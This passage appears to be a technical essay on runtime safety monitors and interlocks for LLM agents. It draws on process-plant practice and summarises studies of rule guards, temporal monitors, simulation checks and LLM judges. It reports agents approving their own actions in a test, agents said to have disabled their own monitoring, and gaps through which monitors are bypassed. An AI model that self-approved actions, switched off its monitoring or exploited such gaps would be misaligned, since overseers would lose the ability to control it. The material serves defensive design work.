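
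Compensating steps fill that gap, but someone has to write them before the run starts. For the migration, each redirection needs a matching step that sends the job back to the old file and copies over anything it has written since. Ordinary code should run these steps, rather than the agent whose behaviour caused the trip. Even good code can erase a colleague's later edits, as Waghmare and Sufi found, so each step should check for changes first and leave the case to a person if it finds any.

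In many systems, revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop it immediately. If an administrator disables an account's login in PostgreSQL, the account can't open new connections, but existing ones keep working until someone ends them. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. The repair program also needs its own credentials, or the trip will lock it out along with the agent.

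A reasonable default for the migration is for the monitor to refuse new actions, give the current transaction a few seconds to finish, end the agent's connections, and then start the compensating steps under a separate account. If the evidence suggests that an attacker controls the agent, the monitor should skip the grace period, because a half-finished migration is easier to repair than a data theft. The right way to stop the agent can therefore depend on the hazard as well as the stage, and the hazard matrix should list it beside the condition that causes the trip.

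After any of these responses, the monitor has to check which actions took effect. A deletion in progress when the trip occurred may have succeeded even though no reply came back. The monitor should mark such actions as unknown and look them up in the database, since assuming they failed could lead the repair program to repeat them.

### Latching and reset

The rate trip in the example shows why a stop needs to latch. If the monitor let the agent continue as soon as the count for the last minute fell below 20, the agent could start again about a minute later, delete another batch and trip again. This cycle could repeat all night even if every trip worked correctly.

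*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with a very strict latch. Before a robot starts a task, the system, SafeGate, compiles a safety contract from a library of hazard templates. The contract contains invariants, which must always hold; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which must never become true. The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it.

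In SafeGate, any violation halts the robot. The halt state is absorbing: the monitor rejects every later action, so the software that plans the robot's movements cannot override the halt. The monitor also records the time, the action and the condition that failed. SafeGate's guards are essentially permissives, but a failed guard ends the task, whereas a failed permissive on the data platform would block one action and let the agent try something else. Ending the task may be sensible for a robot near people, but an agent that makes hundreds of database calls would rarely finish a task under this rule.

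Obi and colleagues do not describe a way to reset the halt. Their main test, on 230 written commands, covered the decision whether to accept a command. They ran the runtime monitor on a real robot but reported only qualitative results, so they give no figure for how often it halted correctly. The absorbing state is still a useful model for the latch, because the agent cannot leave it through its own actions.

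In a plant, a reset usually works only once the trip condition has cleared, and it allows the equipment to be started but doesn't start it. An operator finds out why the equipment tripped, then restarts it as a separate step. An agent needs the same separation between reset and restart. The monitor also has to read its trusted state again, because approvals may have expired and other programs may have changed the data while the agent was stopped. The transcript still contains the plan that led to the trip, so restarting from it may well repeat the mistake. A fresh start with a short account of what happened is probably safer.

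The latch also has to survive a restart. Many companies run agents under software that automatically relaunches any program that stops. If the monitor keeps the latch in the agent's own process, the relaunch clears it without anyone deciding that it should be cleared. The monitor should store the latch separately and attach it to the task and to the account the agent uses. Otherwise the agent, or another agent it has called for help, could continue the task in a new session.

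A latch is for conditions that suggest something is wrong with the run. If the monitor pauses an agent because a database is busy, it can let the agent resume when the load drops, as with the temporary stops in the ICARUS detector.

### Tripping on a prediction

A trip that waits for a limit may leave too little time to act. A monitor can instead estimate where the run is heading and stop it earlier. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that does this. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that checks only for a violation would act at ten minutes, when the pan may already have boiled dry.

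ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. The system then counts how often the robot moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. For example, when the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. These counts produce a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

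A dangerous move may never appear in a small set of recordings, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible. If a state has two possible successors and all 18 recorded moves went to the safe one, the unsafe one still gets a probability of (0 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 5%.

ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is away. At each step, the robot returns to the kitchen with probability 0.7, stays away with probability 0.2, and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If returning always leads to a safe ending, the probability p of staying safe satisfies p = 0.7 + 0.2p, so p = 0.875. A monitor that intervenes when p is below 0.9 would step in now, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. Since the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can compute these values in advance and look them up in less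 than 50 milliseconds.

#### Warnings in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a driving simulator, using software that contains no LLM, and learned each chain from 30 runs. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. How far ahead it warned and how many false alarms it gave depended on the threshold.

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
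|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At the threshold that gave the 38.66-second warning, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, which makes the warning less impressive. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, which is plenty of time to brake, but the other three came less than a second ahead. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, was too short for a trip to use, because ProbGuard takes ten times as long to calculate the risk in this setting.

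Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. Set to 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most cautious setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The paper doesn't give REDriver's false-alarm rate, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

#### Stopping or warning a household agent

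In the other test, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did simulated household tasks. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop at 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop at 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop at 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
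| Warn at 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs, but it also lost roughly one completed task for every unsafe run it prevented. The ratio was worse at the strictest setting, where unsafe runs fell by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49. The chain was evidently not very good at distinguishing unsafe runs from those that would have completed the task.

The warning did much better on this measure. It cut unsafe runs by 27 points and lowered task completion by only 12 points. But the warning is plain text, and the agent can ignore it. In plant terms, the warning is an alarm and the agent is the operator, so the warning can reduce how often the trip has to act but cannot replace the trip.

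Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs per task are far too few for a statistical guarantee. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% sure that the estimated chance of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the truth. They also point out that the chain doesn't account for history unless the chosen facts capture it. For example, a chain that records only whether a backup exists would treat a migration the same way whether or not an earlier attempt had failed. The counts also come from one agent, so a company that switches to a new model has to collect them again.

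On the data platform, it makes sense to use such a prediction to slow the agent down or alert a person, while keeping the fixed limit of 20 files as the trip. A wrong prediction then delays the agent somewhat, and the limit still applies if the monitor fails to predict a problem.

### Bypasses

Even a good interlock sometimes has to be bypassed, or temporarily disabled. A technician can't repair the high-level sensor on the tank while it is in service, and some plants can't start up without briefly suspending a low-flow trip. A bypass removes the interlock's protection, often when the plant is less predictable than usual. Plants therefore control who may apply a bypass, how long it may last, and what takes the interlock's place. The same controls suit bypasses of a monitor's checks.

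| Control | Tank sensor under repair | Reference check switched off on the data platform |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The shift manager approves it, and the technician can't | The data's owner approves it, and neither the agent nor its user can |
| Time limit | Four hours, after which someone must approve it again | One hour, after which the software restores the check |
| Compensating measure | Filling at a quarter of the normal rate, with someone reading the level at the tank | Deleted files go to a recoverable store, at no more than one a minute |
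| Visible status | A lamp in the control room and an entry in the shift handover | A notice on the operations screen and a mark on every decision made without the check |
| Log | Who applied it, why, and when it ended | The same, plus every action the check would have blocked |

Of the controls on a bypass, people are most likely to skip the compensating measure, which should be based on the process safety time. Filling the tank at a quarter of the normal rate makes the level rise 1 cm a minute instead of 4, so the person at the tank has four times as long to notice and respond. Without a compensating measure, the company is accepting more risk for a few hours.

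At Buncefield the high-level switch was effectively bypassed because its test lever had no padlock. None of these controls applied, since nobody had decided to disable the switch and nothing in the control room showed that it was disabled. The same kind of accident can easily happen in software. A developer comments out a check to test something and forgets to restore it, or an administrator raises the trip limit from 20 files to 2,000 for one large clean-up and leaves it there. Neither change looks like a bypass in the code. The monitor's operators should therefore treat any change that weakens a check as a bypass, including changes to limits, the list of covered tools, and the accounts the monitor uses to read its state.

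Approvals need a similar distinction. When a person approves one deletion after seeing the file and its references, they meet a condition of the rule, and the check is still working. Clicking "always allow" is a bypass because it suspends the check for every later deletion, usually with no time limit, and people often do it only to stop the requests. The button should at least set an expiry time and limit the permission to one kind of action. The engineer who urgently needs a role during an outage, an hour after the approval expired, also needs a bypass. A prepared emergency procedure can grant the role for thirty minutes, alert a second person and record the reason.

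An agent should never be able to apply a bypass or infer permission for one from its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An instruction to finish a job does not count as a bypass request. A valid request names the check, the reason and the end time, and reaches the monitor through an account the agent cannot use.

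Someone may still find a way to switch the whole monitor off. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room refuses all requests from the jobs it covers if anyone disables or tampers with the system. An agent on the data platform could work under the same rule if the database accepted its writes only with a short-lived pass from the monitor. If someone switched the monitor off, the passes would expire and the writes would stop. However, an ordinary fault in the monitor would also stop every agent.

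## What evaluates the rule: fixed logic, simulation or another model

On the fuel tank, the logic solver compares the level with 19.92 m and decides whether to close the valve. This device is usually a relay (a simple electrical switch) or a safety PLC (an industrial controller built for safety work), according to training slides from the equipment maker Honeywell (2017). A diagram from ISA SafeSec (2024), a functional safety industry event, shows the controller's program as "If.. do".

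Engineers prefer simple logic because they can check it, even when a plant could afford something more sophisticated. A relay or a short program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. If a trip depends on three yes-or-no signals, a technician can test all eight combinations and expect the same results next year. Nobody can test a language model that way, because its input is free text.

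The logic solver must also work when the ordinary controls fail, as the plant engineering website Instrumentation Tools points out. Engineers therefore keep the two separate, and the vapour recovery unit described by HSE shows what can happen when they don't. Safety rules in an agent's prompt lack this separation because the model that makes the mistake also applies the rules.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Designers of agent monitors have tried both approaches, and their monitors use four main decision methods.

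| What decides | Inputs | Decision step | Running cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over current state | The proposed call and trusted state | Evaluate fixed conditions | Usually under a millisecond | The order of earlier events, and hazards with no rule |
| Temporal monitor | The same, plus a stream of events | Update a few stored values, then evaluate | Microseconds per event, plus the cost of delivering events | Events that never reach the monitor |
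| Simulation | The proposed call, the full state and a model of the system | Apply the call to a copy and check the result | Under a millisecond for a small power grid, over a minute for a chemical plant | Errors in the model or its starting state |
| A second language model | Text describing the call and the situation | Ask for a verdict | Another model call, often several seconds or more | Facts it overlooks, and mistakes it shares with the agent |

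### Rules over current state

The condition guard that Zheng and colleagues tested is a monitor of this kind. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general one, which checks every tool call against three types of rule. A permit makes a class of action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no error occurs during evaluation.

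On the data platform, a permit could let the agent delete files during a clean-up. A requirement would limit this to files that no job refers to, and a forbid would block the deletion of files that the company must keep for a court case. The permit can't override either rule, so adding a broad permit doesn't weaken them.

The condition about errors is easy to leave out. Without it, a monitor that can't read the list of files under legal protection could treat a file as unprotected, just as a broken query can make a file look unused. LeanGuard blocks the call when it can't read the list.

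Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. This proof is stronger evidence than testing, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. An LLM-based tool drafted the rules from written policies, and people then corrected them.

The guard was tested with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Encoding the policies took 45 rules for 43 tools. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, and to 68.9% when refusals included neither.

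LeanGuard reduced success on harmless tasks much more in a second test, in which attackers tried to misuse the agents. Success on these tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The agents had permission to read data but not to change it, and most of the harmless tasks required changes. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, success on them stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Most of the overall drop on harmless tasks therefore came from missing permissions for legitimate work.

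*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title, so any finite set of rules for an agent that can write programs will fail to certify some safe ones. The paper also shows what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. To allow every plan it must allow and refuse every plan it must refuse, the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. Any other plan can be either allowed or refused. For the data platform, the team could list the clean-ups and promotions the agent must be able to do, confirm that none of them is forbidden, and block everything else.

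Rules on tool calls also miss harm an agent can cause without calling a tool. In the customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that worked through the agent's written reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

### Rules over the order of events

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a temporal monitor lets an incident-response agent carry out a destructive repair only if an approval was completed within the last six steps and a checkpoint (a saved copy to restore from) within the last three. The same rule works for deleting a file, and the monitor checks it by comparing the two step counts with these limits.

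The monitor adds one to both *a* and *c* at every step. It resets *a* to zero when a new approval completes and *c* when a new checkpoint completes, so it doesn't need to search the whole log each time. In the example below, each event counts as one step.

| Step | Event | *a* | *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval for the file completes | 0 | none yet | |
| 2 | Checkpoint completes | 1 | 0 | |
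| 3 | Agent lists a folder | 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | Agent reads a job log | 3 | 2 | |
| 5 | Agent searches for references | 4 | 3 | |
| 6 | Agent requests the deletion | 5 | 4 | Block, checkpoint too old |
| 7 | New checkpoint completes | 6 | 0 | |
| 8 | Agent requests the deletion | 7 | 1 | Block, approval too old |
| 9 | New approval completes | 0 | 2 | |
| 10 | Agent requests the deletion | 1 | 3 | Allow |

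A monitor that checked only whether an approval and a checkpoint existed would have allowed all three requests.

The wording of the rule determines what happens after a block. This rule applies to the current request, so the agent can recover at step 10. If the rule were instead that the agent must never request a deletion without a fresh approval, the request at step 8 would break it, and blocking that request wouldn't remove it from the history. The monitor would therefore also refuse the valid request at step 10. That amounts to a latched trip, which a designer might want but should choose deliberately.

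Counting steps is also fragile. If someone configures the monitor to ignore read-only events, steps 3 to 5 disappear from its count. The first deletion request then comes two steps after the approval and one after the checkpoint, so the monitor allows it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes its limits of six and three as illustrative and notes that measuring freshness in real time requires timestamps. Timestamps suit the data platform better, because an agent's step can take a second or an hour.

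A rule for restoring the checkpoint may need to require that nobody has changed the file since the checkpoint was made, instead of setting an age limit. LeanGuard's rule language can express this with an operator called SINCE, which checks that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.

#### What these monitors catch and cost

The incident-response experiment paired the temporal monitor with a second monitor that checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. The temporal monitor alone let through two of six unsafe requests: a report to an unapproved address and one with secret text that the application had wrongly labelled as safe. The report monitor alone also let through two, because it had no record of approvals. Together, they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

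In another test, the monitor's accuracy depended on the events it received. The agent obtained approval for one incident and then tried to send a report about another. The monitor blocked the report when the events included the incident's identifier and allowed it when they didn't. When the monitor received only the reporting tool's events, and none about approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

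In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) combined time rules with checks on location and text for a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations. One rule allows the release of a patient's record only after a recent approval for that patient and recipient. They wrote nine legitimate sequences of calls and nine attacks, in which most calls look acceptable individually.

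| Monitor | Attacks stopped, of 9 | Legitimate sequences refused, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each call, with no memory | 3 | 3 |
| Time rules alone | 2 | 0 |
| Time, location and text checks together | 9 | 0 |

The check with no memory refused legitimate work because it couldn't account for an earlier approval. But the temporal rules alone stopped even fewer attacks, so a temporal monitor can't replace the other checks. The perfect score from combining them should be treated with some caution, because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules.

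The combined monitor took about 5 microseconds per event on a desktop-class processor. Getting the events to a monitor can take longer. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor attached, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, even though these monitors did no real checking. All these times are short for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose an action.

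Kekatos and colleagues also deliberately bypassed their own monitor. Three tools could place a patient's record in a forbidden location without going through the location check. The agent could also call the tool that grants approvals, and it approved its own release of a record. They fixed the self-approval problem by recording who issued each approval and ignoring any issued by the agent. The rules were correct in both cases, so reviewing the rules alone would have missed the problems.

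### Simulating the action first

Some hazards appear only after an action takes effect. When an operator disconnects a power line, its load shifts to other lines and may overload one of them. Readings taken beforehand don't show this overload, so the monitor has to calculate it.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a simulation-based monitor for a standard test grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. When an agent proposes a command, the monitor applies it to a copy of the grid's current state and solves the equations for the power flows. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, every line and generator remains within its limits, and the number of customers who lose power stays within set limits. The whole check takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

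Instead of an LLM, the test used a program that deliberately chose unsafe commands most of the time, producing 421 in 500 trials. A command-format check let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. However, TwinGridShield's own equations had decided which commands counted as unsafe, so this result mainly confirms that TwinGridShield works as written.

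Rafy then gave the monitor wrong information about the grid, which makes for a more useful test.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands released when load readings were wrong | Unsafe commands released when the real line limits were lower than the monitor's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the load readings went in both directions and partly cancelled out, but the line limits were all too high. If the monitor has a limit of 100 megawatts for a line that can carry only 80, it will accept a command that puts 90 on the line. A designer who suspects such errors can set the monitor's limit at 80, but it will then block some safe commands on lines that can carry 100.

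On a data platform, which has no equivalent of power-flow equations, a monitor can sometimes run the agent's change on a recent copy of the database and count the jobs that fail. The copy may lack a reference that someone added a minute ago, so it would need the same freshness checks as any other source.

### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives a description of the proposed action and the situation and returns a verdict. It needs no formal rules and can assess things that are hard to put into rules, such as whether a message reveals confidential information. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, a flight under medical protection carries ammunition. The cargo field on the flight's form contains only the word "cargo", and the ammunition is listed in the free-text notes, so a check on the form's fields would miss it.

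A judge can also get facts wrong that a simple program would get right. Sankar and colleagues had the largest of their Qwen models review completed runs. It flagged 88 of the runs with the guard and its hints, although the guard had approved every call in them. An audit found some real problems, including policy requirements that the formal rules didn't cover. But the judge also objected to 18 activations of phone roaming even though the records showed the customer's line was abroad. A judge with this record is more useful for finding missing rules afterwards than for deciding which calls go ahead.

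If a monitor uses a judge while the agent runs, it seems sensible to handle the judge's verdicts the way Kekatos and colleagues handled uncertain evidence. Their text check was a simple list of keywords, so they recorded its matches as presumed violations. By default, their system sends presumed violations to a person and automatically refuses only definite ones. Similarly, a judge could pause an action for review but not release one that a fixed rule has blocked.

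### Five validation methods on one simulated plant

Few experiments compare these approaches on the same task. The most detailed so far uses OperAItor, a simulated plant built by Vyas and Mercangöz. The plant makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour in a reactor and a distillation column. Its twenty fault scenarios include failed pumps, lost cooling, a leaking drum and a biased pressure sensor, and half of them combine two or three faults. An agent may change setpoints, start standby pumps, adjust the feed rate and request a few auxiliary operations. Eleven interlocks take priority over its commands, and six of them stop the whole plant.

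Every command first had to pass a basic check of its format and range. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five ways of deciding whether to carry it out:

- With no validation, the system applied the first command that passed the basic check.
- With an LLM judge, a second call to the same model assessed whether the command fitted the fault, moved the plant in the right direction and stayed clear of the trip limits.
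- With a digital twin, the system simulated the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. It looked for a proposal that restored normal operation and, failing that, used the best one that improved on doing nothing.
- With the ADMIT rules, fixed checks covered the agent's authority, the operating procedure and the evidence ledger.
- With ADMIT and simulation, the system also rejected a command if the 30-minute projection crossed a trip limit or cut the safety margin too far.

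The safety margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the trip limit. If a reactor's normal pressure is 3.0 bar and its limit is 4.0 bar, a pressure of 3.5 bar gives a margin of (4.0 − 3.5) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 0.5. The system rejects a command that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. If the pressure would peak at 3.5 bar without the command and at 3.8 bar with it, the smallest margin falls by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the system rejects the command even though 3.8 bar is below the limit.

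#### Plant stops and recovered losses

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios. Each cell below gives the number of stops, followed in brackets by the saving in thousands of dollars compared with using no agent.

| Model | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT rules | ADMIT and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 (179) | 11 (135) | 5 (260) | 5 (259) | 6 (237) |
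| GPT-5 nano | 7 (233) | 6 (245) | 7 (232) | 5 (265) | 7 (237) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 7 (234) | 8 (209) | 7 (238) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 7 (234) | 7 (235) | 7 (238) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (109) | 15 (70) | 12 (131) | 7 (235) | 9 (197) |

In the first row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted only when a fault first appeared or when a new serious alarm or pump failure followed. The diagnosis and feedback also differed, so comparing the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of deciding more often.

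The savings figures add little information beyond the stop counts. Without an agent, faults cost the plant about $399,000 over the twenty scenarios, and $360,000 of that is an assumed charge of $20,000 for each of the 18 stops.

For Llama, the smallest model, the ADMIT rules nearly halved the number of stops, while the judge increased it. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the ADMIT rules, so the improvement probably didn't come mainly from blocking bad commands. Filling in the required record and receiving specific feedback may have helped Llama settle on an action, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the checks.

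The judge reduced the number of stops in only one row, by one, and increased it by two in the first row and for Llama. Vyas and Mercangöz found that the judge let through some commands that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped. The judge was the same model as the agent, so they may also have made the same mistakes.

Validation made almost no difference for Qwen and Mistral. Seven scenarios were hard for nearly every combination; four involved lost cooling and three involved a leaking drum. A separate analysis found that no single permitted action could have kept the plant within its limits in the four cooling scenarios, so a validator could not have prevented those failures by choosing a different action.

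#### Why the methods rejected commands

A check on format and range can miss a harmful command. When a drum leaked, the unvalidated GPT-5 nano agent lowered the drum's target level. The command was permitted and within range, but the controller lowers the level by draining the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. Guided by the digital twin's simulation, the agent instead lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature target at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

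The digital twin applied a very strict test for full recovery. In the repeated-decision runs, it accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so the results depended heavily on revised proposals and the twin's use of partial remedies. It mostly rejected commands because the simulated plant stopped or didn't recover. The ADMIT rules more often rejected a proposal for errors in its record, such as a missing procedure step or a citation to evidence that wasn't in the ledger. A high rejection rate could therefore result from dangerous commands or from errors in the record, so it is a poor measure of how well a validator protects the plant.

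In a separate test, the ADMIT checks blocked 12 of 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals. Four of these were attempts to bypass a protective function.

#### Perfect information and a stopped clock

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state, including the hidden faults. A real twin would have to estimate that state from instruments, some of them faulty. TwinGridShield's results with wrong line limits suggest how much errors in the twin could matter, though they may affect a chemical plant quite differently from a power grid.

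The plant's clock paused during each decision, so slow validation carried no penalty. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds per decision without validation, 20 with the judge, 28 with the ADMIT rules and 118 with the digital twin. Qwen took 398 seconds (6.6 minutes) with ADMIT and simulation. In one scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, and the plant stops 6.9 minutes later if nobody acts. If the clock had kept running, Qwen's decision would have arrived about 16 seconds before the stop, probably too late to help.

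Each combination was run only once, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. The fall from 13 to 7 for Llama is less likely to be chance, but it still needs to be replicated.

### A valve that cannot move

OperAItor records what the controller requests, what the agent changes, what the interlocks command and what the equipment does. These can differ. When the reactor pressure reaches 4.0 bar, an interlock commands the hydrogen vent to open fully, but in one fault the vent can't open beyond 20%. It then releases too little gas, even though the sensor reading and the decision are both right.

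The plant's design partly allows for this. The same interlock also cuts the heating and opens a separate blowdown valve. If the pressure still rises to 4.35 bar, another interlock restricts the feed and stops the plant. None of these actions depends on the faulty vent opening further.

An agent monitor can have the same problem after a correct decision. Suppose it detects too many deletions and orders the database to end the agent's connections, but an administrator has removed the monitor's permission to end them. If the monitor records the stop as complete when it sends the order, the deletions continue while the dashboard shows a successful trip. Before recording the stop as complete, the monitor should check that the agent's connections are no longer in the list of open connections and that no new deletions appear in the log. If either check fails, it needs a way to stop the agent that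 doesn't rely on the same database permission, such as blocking the agent's network access.

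## Independence between protection layers and common-cause failure

A second way to stop the agent, such as blocking its network access, helps only if it still works when the first has failed. If the administrator who removed the monitor's database permission also removed its access to the firewall, neither method will work. Industrial plants use tests to decide whether a safeguard counts as a separate layer, and a simple formula to estimate how much a shared weakness reduces protection.

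### When a safeguard counts as a layer

Layers of protection analysis is a method for deciding how many safeguards a hazard needs. Under this method, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable, according to Primatech, a process safety consultancy. It is effective if it prevents the harm when it works as designed. According to *rules for independent protection layer ipl*, a guide from The Petro Solutions, an independent safeguard must work whatever started the hazard and share no components with another layer that the analysts have already counted. A safeguard is auditable if someone can check its claimed effect and failure rate.

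Primatech points out that a safeguard can count as an independent protection layer for one hazard scenario and not for another. At Buncefield, the level alarms could have counted if a supervisor had sent fuel to the wrong tank, because the gauge would still have shown the level rising. They couldn't count when the gauge stuck, because they depended on it.

The same questions apply to the data platform. Suppose a document wrongly tells the agent that an artifact is obsolete, and the agent tries to delete it while a job still uses it. The team might list four safeguards:

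- An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count, because the misled model applies it.
- A judge model that reads the agent's conversation is doubtful, because it reads the same document.
- A condition guard counts if it queries the references itself, under its own account.
- A backup counts against permanent loss of the data, but not against the job failing overnight.

Some designs use several layers that each check something different. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes one layer for the user's intent and policy, one for the state of the environment, and one for physical movement, because the information for each check becomes available at a different stage. This gives good coverage, but if only one of the three layers can detect a particular hazard, the design has only one layer of protection against it, and multiplying three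 miss rates is not a valid way to estimate the risk.

### Why control and protection are separate

Plants separate control from protection because a fault in the control system often starts the hazard. In the vapour recovery unit described by HSE, a single control system fault both started the hazard and removed the protection.

The control and safety systems also have different jobs. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the arrangement at ATLAS, a large particle detector at CERN. The control system brings the detector's parts into the condition needed for taking data. A dedicated Detector Safety System, with its own redundancy, can override normal operation and put the equipment into a safe state. CMS, another CERN detector, uses a different arrangement suited to its design.

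How much separation a facility needs depends on the risk. The US rules for nuclear power plants, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, have one criterion for the independence of protection systems and another for separating protection from control. In its guidance for small research reactors, the US nuclear regulator, NRC, accepts that most can keep the risk to the public acceptably low without separating protection from control, but says that some, such as high-power test reactors, may need separation.

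For an agent, the control system is the model together with its prompt, tools and runner. Teams change these often, so a check that lives inside the runner can disappear in a routine update. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends independent policy gates that the agent cannot waive. An agent that can delete company data probably needs a separate system, though one that only drafts reports may not.

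### The beta-factor model

Suppose two safeguards, or channels, each miss a demand with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability p². At p = 1%, both miss one demand in 10,000.

The beta-factor model allows for a shared cause. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's misses comes from causes that defeat both channels at once. Both channels can then miss in two ways:

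- A shared cause defeats them together, with probability βp.
- Each channel misses for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)p, and the two misses happen to coincide. The probability of this is ((1 − β)p)².

Adding the two gives the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The result is approximate because a shared-cause failure and independent failures of both layers could occur on the same demand, but this overlap is tiny when p is small. With p = 1% and β = 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.00009. The joint failure rate is about 0.00059, mostly from the shared cause, which is nearly six times the 0.0001 expected if the layers failed independently.

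The first term shrinks in proportion to p and the second in proportion to p², so the shared cause accounts for a larger share of joint misses as the channels improve. When β and p are both small, the shared cause accounts for most joint misses once β exceeds roughly p. The table gives joint misses per million demands.

| Each channel misses | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 14,025 | 48,916 |
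| 1% | 100 | 590 | 4,629 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 51 | 460 |

If two channels are independent, cutting each one's miss rate tenfold cuts their joint misses a hundredfold. At β = 0.46, the same improvement cuts joint misses only about tenfold, which is the gain from improving a single channel.

A third channel exposed to the same shared cause helps little. At p = 1% and β = 5%, it would reduce joint misses from 590 per million to about 501, because the shared cause accounts for 500 of them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this model to AI reviewers and shows that adding reviewers with the same shared components cannot reduce joint misses below the rate set by the shared causes. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and shared causes account for more than one percentage point of that, adding one reviewer whose misses are independent works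 better than adding any number that share the components.

Ghanem and Al-Bander put the β values expected under IEC 61508 at roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of different designs. Engineers usually estimate β with a structured checklist because joint failures of good equipment are too rare to count. For agent monitors, they can count joint failures directly on a set of test actions.

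### Yang's test of rules and model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with 1,119 labelled agent actions. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 180 deserved a warning, and 379 were harmless. The main test had one rule layer and four model judges. The rule layer has 174 text patterns and comes from AgentTrust, a monitor from Yang's own project. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person.

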